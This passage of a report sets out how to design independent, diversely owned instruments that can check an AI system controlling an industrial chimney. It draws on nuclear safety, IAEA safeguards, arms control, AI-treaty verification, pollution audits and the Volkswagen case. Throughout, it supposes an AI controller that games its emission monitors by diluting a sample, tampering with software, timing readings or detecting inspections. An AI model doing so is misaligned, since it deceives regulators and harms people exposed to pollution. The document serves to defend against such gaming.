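| A | Analogue and digital electronics | 7 | 11 |
| B | A microprocessor and a programmable logic chip | 9 | 8 |
| C | Two different microprocessors | 12 | 2 |

The criteria don't all have the same weight, so the totals are only a rough guide. Still, instruments that use fundamentally different technologies also differ in many other ways, while designers who stay within one technology have to add almost all of those differences deliberately.

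The NRC researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet quantify the effect of diversity, so the strategies rest on qualitative judgement. The researchers also provide a scoring method, but the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, warns that this method has not been benchmarked and shouldn't be the only basis for claiming adequate diversity.

Revision 9 of that guidance, issued in May 2024, is more flexible than the 1993 policy, which required a diverse backup whenever a common failure could disable a safety function. An applicant may now show instead that other measures prevent or limit the failure, or that it isn't significant for the plant's overall risk. The backup is still required if the failure is significant and the other measures are inadequate. The control room also needs independent and diverse displays and manual controls for the most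 important safety functions, unless the applicant proposes another approach that is equally safe.

An applicant who relies on diversity within the digital system must meet conditions that an inspector can check. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts may not share a power supply, memory, data bus or communications module whose failure could defeat that function. They also may not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. Designers can easily overlook this kind of link, such as a single laptop used to configure three instruments.

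Testing can replace diversity only in very simple devices, because the tests have to cover every combination and every sequence of inputs. An instrument with three 16-bit inputs has about 280 trillion combinations. Testing each combination once would take about nine years at a million tests a second, and testing them in different sequences would take even longer.

The NRC guidance concerns accidental design defects. A risk analysis may show that a defect is unlikely to cause harm, but it can't measure how likely an AI system is to find a shared weakness it can use to improve its score. A plant that wants protection from tampering should adopt the guidance's conditions on shared parts but not its exemption for low risk.

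### The conditions for redefining the kilogram

The nuclear rules specify how systems must differ but not how closely their measurements must agree. Metrologists had to settle both before they redefined the kilogram. Until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder called the international prototype. The new definition fixes the value of the Planck constant, so laboratories first had to measure that constant accurately in terms of the old kilogram.

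They had two methods, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) describes as independent. A Kibble balance, formerly called a watt balance, compares mechanical power with electrical power. The X-ray crystal density (XRCD) method compares an unknown mass with the mass of a single atom, in practice by working out how many atoms a silicon sphere contains.

The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM) set the conditions and changed its wording on agreement across the BIPM's *Recommendation 1 of the 12th CCM* (2010), *Recommendation 1 of the 14th CCM* (2013) and *Recommendation 1 of the 16th CCM* (2017).

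| Condition | 2010 | 2013 | Committee's finding in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experiments | At least three | At least three | Met |
| Methods | Both | Both | Met |
| Relative standard uncertainty | At most 5 parts in 10⁸ for each of the three, and at most 2 for at least one | The same | Met |
| Agreement | Consistent at the 95% level of confidence | "Consistent values" | Absent from the list of conditions met |

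The 2013 text required "at least three independent experiments, including work from watt balance and XRCD experiments". Two more conditions concerned the mass standards and the procedures for using the new definition. Laboratories had to compare the standards in their experiments with the prototype as directly as possible. Both methods needed a mass standard, so if all the standards had been wrong by the same fraction, every value of the Planck constant would have shifted by that fraction and the results would still have agreed.

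It is doubtful that the experiments met the agreement condition. In the same 2017 recommendation, the committee noted that the most recent results with uncertainties below 5 parts in 10⁸ failed the standard chi-squared test. This test adds up the squared differences from the mean, each scaled by its uncertainty, and checks whether the total is larger than chance would explain. The 2013 text called for only three consistent experiments, so one could argue that it was enough for three of the results to agree. A plant's specification shouldn't allow that argument, because an operator could then pick the readings that agree.

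The committee went ahead, expecting the recommended value to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. CODATA, which recommends values for physical constants, found its data "somewhat inconsistent", according to a BIPM record. It increased the uncertainty of the Planck constant from 6 to 10 parts in 10⁹, which reduced the disagreements to an acceptable level.

Metrologists also kept comparing their kilogram measurements. In the third comparison, from September 2024 to December 2025, the BIPM and five national institutes used Kibble balances, China's institute used a related joule balance, and three others used silicon spheres. Because the experiments still disagree, laboratories calibrate weights for others using a consensus value instead of their own results. The BIPM calculates this value as the plain average of the last three comparisons, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms, or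 2 parts in 10⁸. Laboratories will use the consensus value until the committee considers the agreement between experiments satisfactory.

Enlarging an uncertainty after a disagreement is sensible when the laboratories are honest, but at the chimney it could cancel a justified alarm. Multiplying all three uncertainties by 2.6 would have done so in the hour when A read 95 kg/h. The plant's specification should therefore forbid enlarging uncertainties after a disagreement, even if all the owners agree to it.

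### A specification for the three instruments

Most of the entries in the table below come from the nuclear rules, and the treatment of calibration draws on the kilogram conditions. The last column lists the conditions under which an inspector should reject the design.

| Item | A, stack analyser | B, mass balance | C, optical sensor | Reject if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | Electrochemical cell, with a pressure probe for gas flow | Weight and chemical analysis of the feed and the captured residue | Absorption of light, with wind speed | Two instruments depend on the same physical effect |
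| Sampling point | Inside the stack | Feed inlet and residue outlet | The plume, seen from outside the fence | One pipe or valve serves two instruments |
| Calibration reference | Bottled gas | Certified weights and reference samples | Sealed gas cell from another laboratory | Two references come from the same batch or laboratory |
| Power | Plant mains with its own battery | Separate generator | Supply from outside the plant | One switch can cut off or disturb two instruments |
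| Clock | Satellite time | Internal clock that the regulator sets by hand | Radio time signal | One source sets two clocks |
| Network | Fixed line to the contractor | Mobile link to the regulator | University network | Two links share equipment, or the AI can write to any of them |
| Software | Analyser maker's program | Regulator's program on another operating system | University's program with its own algorithm | Two instruments share code or an update server |
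| Supplier | First supplier | Second supplier | Third supplier | The parts lists show a common circuit board |
| Staff | Contractor's technicians | Regulator's inspectors | University researchers | One person or laptop services two instruments |

Below the table, the specification should give the agreed uncertainties, the averaging period and the alarm threshold. Inspectors should check each row individually rather than add up a score, because eight good rows don't make up for a network switch that can rewrite all three readings.

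The physical principle needs to be checked in more detail than its name provides. Many stack analysers measure concentration by the absorption of light. If instrument A is one of these, a second gas that absorbs the same wavelength could raise the readings of both A and C, even if the two have different makers, owners and positions.

The clock can matter even if every sensor is accurate. Suppose the plant emits 60 kg in one hour, 140 in the next and 60 in the one after. If a single source sets all three clocks and someone shifts it by half an hour, the peak falls across two recorded hours. All three instruments then report 100 kg for each, which is just within the permit. (A permit that limited every 60-minute period, rather than each clock hour, would prevent this.)

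The calibration references can't differ in every respect, because all three instruments have to report in kilograms. Each reference should trace back to the kilogram through a different laboratory, so that one bad gas bottle or certificate affects only one instrument.

### Why physics usually matters more than brand

A second brand of analyser on A's sampling line would not have helped, because the clean air would have reached it too. To keep A, B and C in agreement at 93 kg/h while the plant emits 140 kg/h, an AI system would have to find three separate actions and get the size of each about right, since an action that was too weak or too strong would cause a disagreement.

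Instruments that work on different physical principles also tend to differ in other ways, as analogue and digital electronics do in the NRC strategies. Few companies make both weighbridges and optical gas sensors, and the two need different software and skills. Two brands of the same kind of instrument may be identical apart from the label.

Sometimes the supplier matters more, because a bad software update can falsify the readings of several instruments even if they work on different physical principles. An AI system that has network access but controls only a few valves would probably find it easier to tamper with the instruments' software than with the physical conditions they measure. A specification needs both rows, and only tests can show whether instruments that meet it also fail independently.

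### What diversity costs

A plant will normally choose its most accurate method first, so a second and third method are likely to be less accurate. Two analysers like A, each with an uncertainty of 4 kg/h, would set off an alarm when they differed by more than 5.7 kg/h, whereas A and C would have to differ by more than 12.6 kg/h. Comparing A with C is still the better way to detect someone diluting the gas in a sampling line that two analysers like A would share.

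Three methods also need three sets of spare parts, tools and trained people, and each instrument needs its own regular checks. The NRC researchers found that several other industries make less use of diversity, partly because of limits on size, weight, power and cost. Preckshot also warns that an organisation new to reactor protection may guarantee diversity but make fundamental errors that a more experienced one would avoid. Similarly, a university group that has never kept an optical sensor running through a winter could add more false readings than it exposes.

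The three pairs of instruments also produce more false alarms, about 1,200 a year by chance at a threshold of 1. That is three times as many as A and B alone, though some fall in the same hour. These figures assume that the owners have stated their uncertainties correctly, but different methods have different systematic errors, and the kilogram experiments show that even the best laboratories can underestimate them. If the true uncertainties were 10 instead of the stated 6, an increase by the factor that CODATA applied to the Planck constant, the A–B pair would produce about 2,000 false alarms a year. The owners can avoid many of these extra alarms by running the instruments side by side for several months before the AI system takes control, and setting the uncertainties from the differences they observe.

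## Who may hold, seal and repair each instrument

Instrument B belongs to the regulator, but its feed meters are inside the plant, where the operator's staff pass them every day. Ownership alone doesn't stop anyone from tampering with them. The formulas based on the number of owners require that only the regulator can change B's output, so the regulator has to control B from the drafting of its requirements until it is scrapped.

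### From purchase to disposal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has faced this problem for decades. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, 2017) examines who could get access to the agency's instruments at each stage of their working lives. The instruments are exposed during use because they run in buildings that belong to the party under inspection, whereas most owners of equipment control the building and can treat this stage as fairly safe. Buying the instruments is also risky, because few customers order such devices and a supplier can easily guess where one is going.

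The same approach works for the regulator's feed meters.

| Stage | How someone could tamper | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Ask for a wireless port that the job doesn't need | Strike out every feature without a stated use |
| Purchase | Sell the regulator an altered unit | Buy anonymously from ordinary stock |
| Delivery | Swap the unit or its software on the way | Collect it from the factory and check the software's hash |
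| Calibration and repair | Fit a changed part | Send its own technicians and put on a new seal afterwards |
| Software update | Slip extra code into the update | Approve and install every update itself |
| Signing | Steal the key | Keep the key inside the sealed case |
| Disposal | Study the old unit, or sign with its key | Cancel the key and destroy the circuit boards |

A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Haddal and colleagues advise getting the hash by a different route than the software, for example by phone if the software was downloaded. Someone who can replace a file on a website can probably also replace the hash posted next to it.

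The people who build an instrument shouldn't be the only ones to look for its weaknesses. Several countries run programmes that develop equipment for the IAEA, and each design is reviewed by a programme other than the one that developed it. Any later modification requires another review. Authorising a new instrument this way can take several years, by which time its security may be out of date.

### Why inspectors share equipment with operators

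The IAEA could avoid many of these difficulties by using only its own instruments, but its agreements with states require it to make full use of their accounting systems and avoid unnecessary duplication. In *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, Tolk and Zendel (2009) give arguments for and against sharing instruments with operators. An operator's instrument may supply data that a strictly independent one couldn't supply. Sharing also splits the cost, disturbs the plant less and reduces the radiation that inspectors receive. For large automated plants, they considered sharing the only viable way to meet the agency's goals.

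But sharing instruments with an operator may lead outsiders to doubt the independence of the IAEA's conclusions. An operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs, or who sees its data, can defeat it more easily. The protective measures may cost more than sharing saves. A shared instrument that the operator can alter isn't an additional independent check, even if the agreement calls it one.

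The IAEA therefore plans for an adversary made up of the operator and the state backing it. This adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It can probably get a copy of the instrument to practise on, and it can make an exact counterfeit of an enclosure it damages. It has access to every cable outside the sealed parts. It can also alter the reading without touching the instrument, by placing shielding or an extra radiation source near the sample, much as the AI system let clean air into A's probe.

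An AI controller lacks a state's factories, but like a state, it has plenty of time to create situations and watch how the equipment responds, which Tolk and Zendel list as an advantage for an adversary.

Operators often ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that in many cases such trust would let operators alter the equipment or the data. If an instrument lacks protections against tampering, no one can validly say whether anyone has ever tampered with it.

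### Seals, signatures and repairs

A tamper-indicating enclosure is a case that shows whether anyone has opened it, though it won't keep a determined person out. According to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008), it must contain the sensor, every cable that carries unsigned data, the electronics that process those data, and the stored keys. An ordinary locked cabinet isn't enough. Once the instrument has signed the data, they can travel over unprotected cables, because any change would invalidate the signature. At one site, signed data crossed the host country's own network and were stored on its computers. If the operator mustn't read the data, the instrument must also encrypt them.

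The distance between the sensor and the signing electronics therefore determines how much cable needs protection. In one plant, the builders ran long cables from the sensors to the electronics without tamper-indicating conduit. Workers later had to fit several hundred metres of it in the finished building, along with sealed junction boxes. Inspectors must also check the conduit and boxes from time to time, under escort and sometimes from scaffolding. Tolk and colleagues recommend signing as close to the sensor as possible. For B, this means putting the signing electronics in the same housing as the feed meter.

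After checking a shared instrument, the IAEA seals it. The operator may then access it only with an inspector present, and IAEA staff maintain the parts that matter for security. The operator saves the cost of that maintenance but may have to wait for someone to arrive when the instrument breaks. The agency must approve software changes in advance, and a large change may need a new vulnerability review. Remote access can save some visits, but it creates a route into the instrument that a physical seal doesn't cover.

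The operator shouldn't necessarily learn that an instrument has failed. Tolk and Zendel warn that an adversary with access to the data knows when equipment is down and can choose to act then. At the chimney, a status light that shows the AI system when fog has blinded C would be a bad idea.

### Why the operator must declare first

The IAEA generally avoids sharing measurements, and when it does share them, it waits until the operator has made its declaration. Suppose a store holds 100 kg of plutonium and the inspector's instrument, through ordinary error, reads 98 kg. An operator that sees this reading first can declare 98 kg, matching the instrument exactly, and keep 2 kg out of the accounts. If the operator has to declare first, it can't know whether the instrument will read 98 or 102.

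Seeing B's reading before setting A can give someone tampering with A a large advantage. At the chimney, an alarm goes off when A and B differ by more than 8.9 kg/h, and B's ordinary error has a standard deviation of 4 kg/h. Someone who can set A to any figure but can't see B has to allow for that error, so they can set A only about 2.3 kg/h below the true value if they want to keep the chance of an alarm at 5%. If they see B's reading first, they can set A almost 8.9 kg/h below that reading every hour without causing an hourly alarm. They could also adjust A to pass the comparison of daily averages.

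An AI controller with live feeds from B and C would have the same advantage. The plant should withhold both feeds from it until A's reading is final.

When the three owners exchange readings, an owner that receives the others' figures before sending its own could adjust its own in response. To prevent this, each owner first sends a hash of its signed reading combined with a long random number, and reveals the reading and the number only after all three hashes have arrived. Without the random number, anyone could discover a reading by hashing all of the few thousand plausible readings and looking for a match.

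### What has changed since 2009

The rules have changed less than the equipment. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) repeated most of the reasons for and against sharing equipment from ten years earlier. It also described the Enhanced Data Authentication System, which its developers had tested in the field at Springfields in the UK. The device sits in the operator's signal line, as near the sensor as possible, and sends inspectors a signed, byte-by-byte copy of the data without disturbing the plant.

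Splitting the signal lets operators keep using their own instruments, but it protects the data only after the split. If the operator has tampered with the sensor, the inspectors receive the same false reading. The device makes the data link more secure, but the operator still owns the instrument.

Finch and colleagues suggested trying shared equipment in plants that seal spent fuel into canisters for burial. Cranes there already weigh the fuel as they move it, so inspectors could use the crane records to track where it went. Operators are unlikely to regard these weights as secret, which removes one of the usual objections to sharing. Inspectors also have good reason to want the weights, because nobody can measure the fuel again once it is underground.

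J-MOX, a much larger case, is a Japanese plant for making reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. It was still under construction in 2024. In *J-MOX Project*, Chew, Emmer and colleagues describe plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. The IAEA, Japan's safeguards office and Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, which operates the plant, each own and maintain some of them. For shared equipment, the IAEA takes part in every step from the first requirements to maintenance. The IAEA still had to determine how to securely split the signals from one of the operator's systems, which measures material left in glove boxes, and how to authenticate the data.

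J-MOX also shows how hard it is to keep owners apart on a complicated project. The three parties standardised components and data-collection software to save money, so a fault in the common software could affect instruments with different owners. Los Alamos National Laboratory was developing the glove-box system for the operator when the IAEA sought its help in designing the safeguards for sharing that same system. An expert who had worked on the project for the operator moved to the IAEA, where he reviews technical documents and drawings. There are good reasons for all of this, since few people know the field, and nothing suggests misconduct. But under the specification for the chimney, an inspector would have to reject shared code and ask hard questions about the staff. (Who pays each owner matters as well.)

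### When neither side trusts the device

The IAEA's rules mostly protect the inspector from the operator, but in arms control the host also needs protection from the inspector. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections would have helped distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

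An instrument that measures a warhead creates the same conflict on a small scale. The inspector needs *authentication*, which is confidence that the device reports accurately on the object, while the host needs *certification*, which is confidence that it doesn't reveal secrets. An *information barrier* around the device can meet the host's need by releasing only a simple answer, such as whether the amount of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold. But the barrier also hides most of the evidence the inspector could use to check the answer.

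Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private before it is used, but only one can be. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a solution. The two sides design the device together and build several identical copies, which the host inspects and certifies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home and examine. The spares stay under a joint seal. Both sides test the copy chosen for the measurement together before using it.

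The host doesn't know which copy the inspector will choose, so any tampering is a gamble. Suppose there are ten copies and the host has altered five. The chance that the inspector measures with an altered copy and takes home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. Altering more or fewer copies wouldn't improve that chance, and altering five carries a 50% chance that the inspector takes home an altered copy. If the inspector takes three copies home, the host's best chance drops to about 13%. These figures assume that the examination finds any alteration in the copies taken home.

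Ordinary testing may not find tampering. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, describes "hidden switches", which make a device work correctly in tests and give false results in use. Inspectors therefore want to take a copy apart, often destroying it. The copy must never have measured a secret object, because the host won't let a device leave once it has. Random selection doesn't help if the jointly agreed design contains a flaw that only one side has noticed, since every copy has the same flaw.

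MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that the practical side of random selection is poorly understood. Both parties also have to guard the copies at different stages. The joint test takes place on the host's premises, where it is hard to insert a known sample without the host finding out which sample it is.

A chimney operator also has secrets, since B's records of what enters the plant could reveal a production recipe. The operator might reasonably insist on certifying that the regulator receives only the mass of the pollutant-forming material.

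### Six layers for AI data centres

The same conflict would arise if rival states agreed to limit the training or use of powerful AI models. An inspector would need to know what thousands of chips had computed, while the host would want to keep its models and data secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspector's task into four questions: whether the host ran the computations it declared, whether those computations comply with the rules, whether its known data centres ran any undeclared computations, and whether it has any hidden data centres.

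They propose six *layers* of verification, each of which is a set of similar methods that could answer all four questions without the others.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips that record and sign what they do | Design flaws and untrusted manufacturers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
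| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who choose to report | A small, loyal group could keep quiet |
| Interviews | Staff who give themselves away | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, including on communications | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" because each relies on different assumptions. A flaw in the chips' security features wouldn't affect a separate power meter, and a flaw in either wouldn't stop an engineer from reporting what they know. The layers also support each other, because tampering with a chip design takes people, any of whom might report it. However, Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce how many people such work requires.

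The layers are not fully independent. The tap and sensor layers would both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so corrupting those computers could defeat both layers at once. To deal with hidden data centres, both would also rely on locked servers or on tracking chips from the factory onwards. Some versions of the chip layer block forbidden work, but inspectors would first have to find the chip factories, probably with the help of intelligence or satellite images. Each layer is only as strong as its answer to the hardest of the four questions, because a violator will choose the weakest point.

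For taps and sensors, Baker and colleagues adapt methods from arms control. All parties would use the same simple, open design. The host would scan the devices for hidden additions, take a random sample apart, and physically limit what they can transmit. The inspector would use suppliers it trusts and put the devices in tamper-evident cases, then check a random sample of the cases. This is a sensible way for two rivals to accept one device, but it gives up diversity of design.

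The inspector would supply and operate the trusted computers and protect them from alteration. The host would control the room around them, search people as they left and limit the information that came out.

Analogue sensors would count computing work in roughly the way B counts material. The inspector would estimate how much power and time the declared work should take, then check whether actual use was higher. Re-running random samples of the work on trusted chips would separately test whether the declaration was accurate. Small amounts of undeclared computing would go unnoticed because they would fall within the margins of error.

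### What exists in 2026

Most of the technical equipment had not been built when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Their list of what still needed development included taps, suitable sensors, tamper-proof server cases, trusted computers, and software to calculate how much power a given computation should use. Existing chip security features probably aren't strong enough to resist a state. For close monitoring, inspectors might need a sensor or tap on every chip, which would mean millions of devices. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

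Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) have since designed a tap that doesn't need a processor trusted by both sides (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). It sits where data enter and leave the data centre and sends the inspector a hash of each message. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the host a copy of everything the inspector receives. The host can confirm that only correct hashes leave the building, but it can't interfere with them. The inspector can later ask to have the original messages checked in a secure facility. If the host has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of exposing this.

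The design assumes that someone watches the building for hidden cables and transmitters. It would make it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the data centre, but wouldn't directly prevent the computing itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

Cryptographic proofs may reduce the need for a trusted device in one part of the problem. FlashProve, an open-source prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces a proof that a specific model gave a specific reply, and anyone can check the proof on their own computer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), generating the proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary use of the model. A valid proof also doesn't show what the host's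 other chips were doing.

None of these projects is a pilot in which rivals jointly monitor a working data centre. The closest precedent Baker and colleagues mention is a narrower pilot, in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. David (in Somerville, 2026) judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, on 1 December 2026, that the technical tools weren't ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

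*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests the power-meter idea on recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia's H200 chips, including some in which training runs are hidden among declared work for users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead models a meter for a whole facility. Power supplies, distribution equipment and possibly batteries sit between that meter and the chips, and they can smooth out the pattern that reveals training. All of this equipment is part of the instrument by the definition used for the chimney, but in most data centres it would belong to the host. An inspector would have to seal it or place the meters between it and the chips.

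## What separate owners have caught and when they fail

Even when seals and signatures stop other people from changing a reading, an instrument's owner can still report a false one. The owner may want to please whoever pays for the work, or may profit from the same false result as the operator. The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

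### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The board could take away a dishonest auditor's certificate and shut down a plant that broke the limits. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. In interviews, auditors and people at the plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That is less than the cost of sampling, so some auditors probably didn't take the samples.

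*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested another arrangement with the board's cooperation. The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and changed the rules for about half of them, picked at random, for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, while the other plants paid their auditors about 24,000 on average. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

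Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at plants that still chose their own auditors. The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat measurements just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
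| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

At the plants that chose their auditor, the auditors reported 7% of dust readings over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings at these plants met the limit, and the auditors' share was 29 percentage points higher. Duflo and colleagues count that difference as false reports of compliance. Assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely.

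Some of the 29% could be honest, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and the colleges didn't. A plant could have run its filters properly for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. But the assigned auditors also arranged their visits in advance, and their readings were much closer to the colleges' repeat readings.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new rules, so the difference didn't arise simply because the assigned auditors were more honest. The auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures, so the improvement came from changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors, not from using different methods.

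The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This makes sense if plants feared the board's harshest penalties, which it reserved for large violations.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, and all of them moved to accuracy pay in the same year. The experiment therefore measures only the combined effect of these changes. To measure each change separately, the researchers would have needed more groups of plants, and 473 plants were too few.

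The parts also depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, neither a central fund nor repeat measurements will help much, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency will get more work. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the samples. Without repeat measurements, the plant can still add a bribe to a generous fee.

Some evidence hints at what the separate parts of the scheme did, although none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other plants, just as auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests the pay had its own effect, unless something else changed at those plants at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants outside the scheme if the colleges had recently checked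 one of their readings there.

Taking more measurements isn't enough. In another arm of the project, retired officials raised the number of government inspections from about two to about four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the project's funders, found no significant fall in pollution in preliminary results. It suggests that an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty.

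Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) required random assignment nationwide and barred auditors with family or financial ties to a plant. But the national rules leave fee payment to later guidelines and also mention audits that a project's owner assigns. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts of interest that arise from how auditors are paid.

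The national rules also settle disagreements by rank. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report is final. A comparator shouldn't work that way, because the official may be wrong.

### Volkswagen on the road and in the laboratory

In the United States, a manufacturer had to send regulators the results of standard laboratory tests before selling a new car. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these tests, and their emissions on the road became known only because a non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars while people drove them. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who did the work, report that the contract was worth about $69,000.

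The university's instrument travelled in the car and took samples from the exhaust pipe. The California Air Resources Board, a state regulator, tested two of the cars on rollers in its own laboratory. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared the nitrogen oxide emissions with the legal limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre.

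| Car | Regulator's laboratory | University's instrument on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |

The report didn't name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both cars as Volkswagens. The third car mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road, except on hilly rural routes, where it emitted about ten times as much.

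A gap this large was enough to detect a problem but not to identify its cause. The portable instrument might have been faulty, so the researchers ran it alongside the regulator's equipment while car B was on the rollers. On the American test cycle, the portable instrument gave 0.015 g/km and the laboratory 0.018. On a European cycle, the figures were 0.035 and 0.037. The portable instrument read slightly low, so correcting it would have made the road results higher.

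The researchers had also checked the cars for fault warning codes before the tests and found none. Cold engines emit more, and the standard laboratory test includes a cold start, while the road tests began with warm engines, so this difference should have made emissions lower on the road than in the laboratory. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km, car B averaged six times the limit but stayed under it on some flat stretches at a steady speed. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

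Identifying the tampering took another 16 months and depended on a regulator that could refuse to approve new models. According to the notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 to fix them. California tested repaired cars in 2015 and found little improvement. The two agencies then said they wouldn't approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted using a "defeat device" (California Air Resources Board, 2015). This software detected official tests and turned the full emission controls on only during them. It affected roughly 482,000 cars in the United States, which emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

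California's laboratory belonged to the regulator and its analysers worked, yet its results were as misleading as the manufacturer's. Separate ownership didn't help, because the car could detect when it was being tested. An AI system at the chimney could do the same if it learned to recognise an inspector's visit, even though every instrument would be accurate that day. Instruments B and C run all the time, so they protect against this better than any number of scheduled visits.

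No rule required the road tests, so this wasn't a success of the regulatory system. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's researchers, wrote that "serendipity played a major role". Volkswagen destroyed documents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*, so each owner should keep its records where the operator can't reach them.

### CFC-11 in the atmosphere

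CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010. Each government reports its own production to the United Nations, and the reported total had been close to zero for years. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and an international group of laboratories called AGAGE provide a second instrument. They measure the gas in the atmosphere at stations around the world, and no producer owns those stations.

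To get from concentrations to emissions, scientists treat the atmosphere as a tank with a slow leak:

emissions = change in the total amount + amount ÷ lifetime

In the mid-2010s, the air held about 5,300 thousand tonnes of CFC-11. The gas has a lifetime of 57 years, so without emissions the total should have fallen by about 93 thousand tonnes a year. It was falling by only about 23 thousand, which meant emissions were around 70 thousand tonnes a year.

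CFC-11 emissions alone didn't contradict the production reports, because old foam in buildings and refrigerators leaks for decades, but that leak should shrink over time. In a 2018 *Nature* paper, Montzka and colleagues at NOAA and other institutions found that emissions after 2012 were about 13 thousand tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade, a rise of 25%. A change in the winds could explain part of the slower decline in concentration. However, the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose and fell with other industrial gases in air from eastern Asia.

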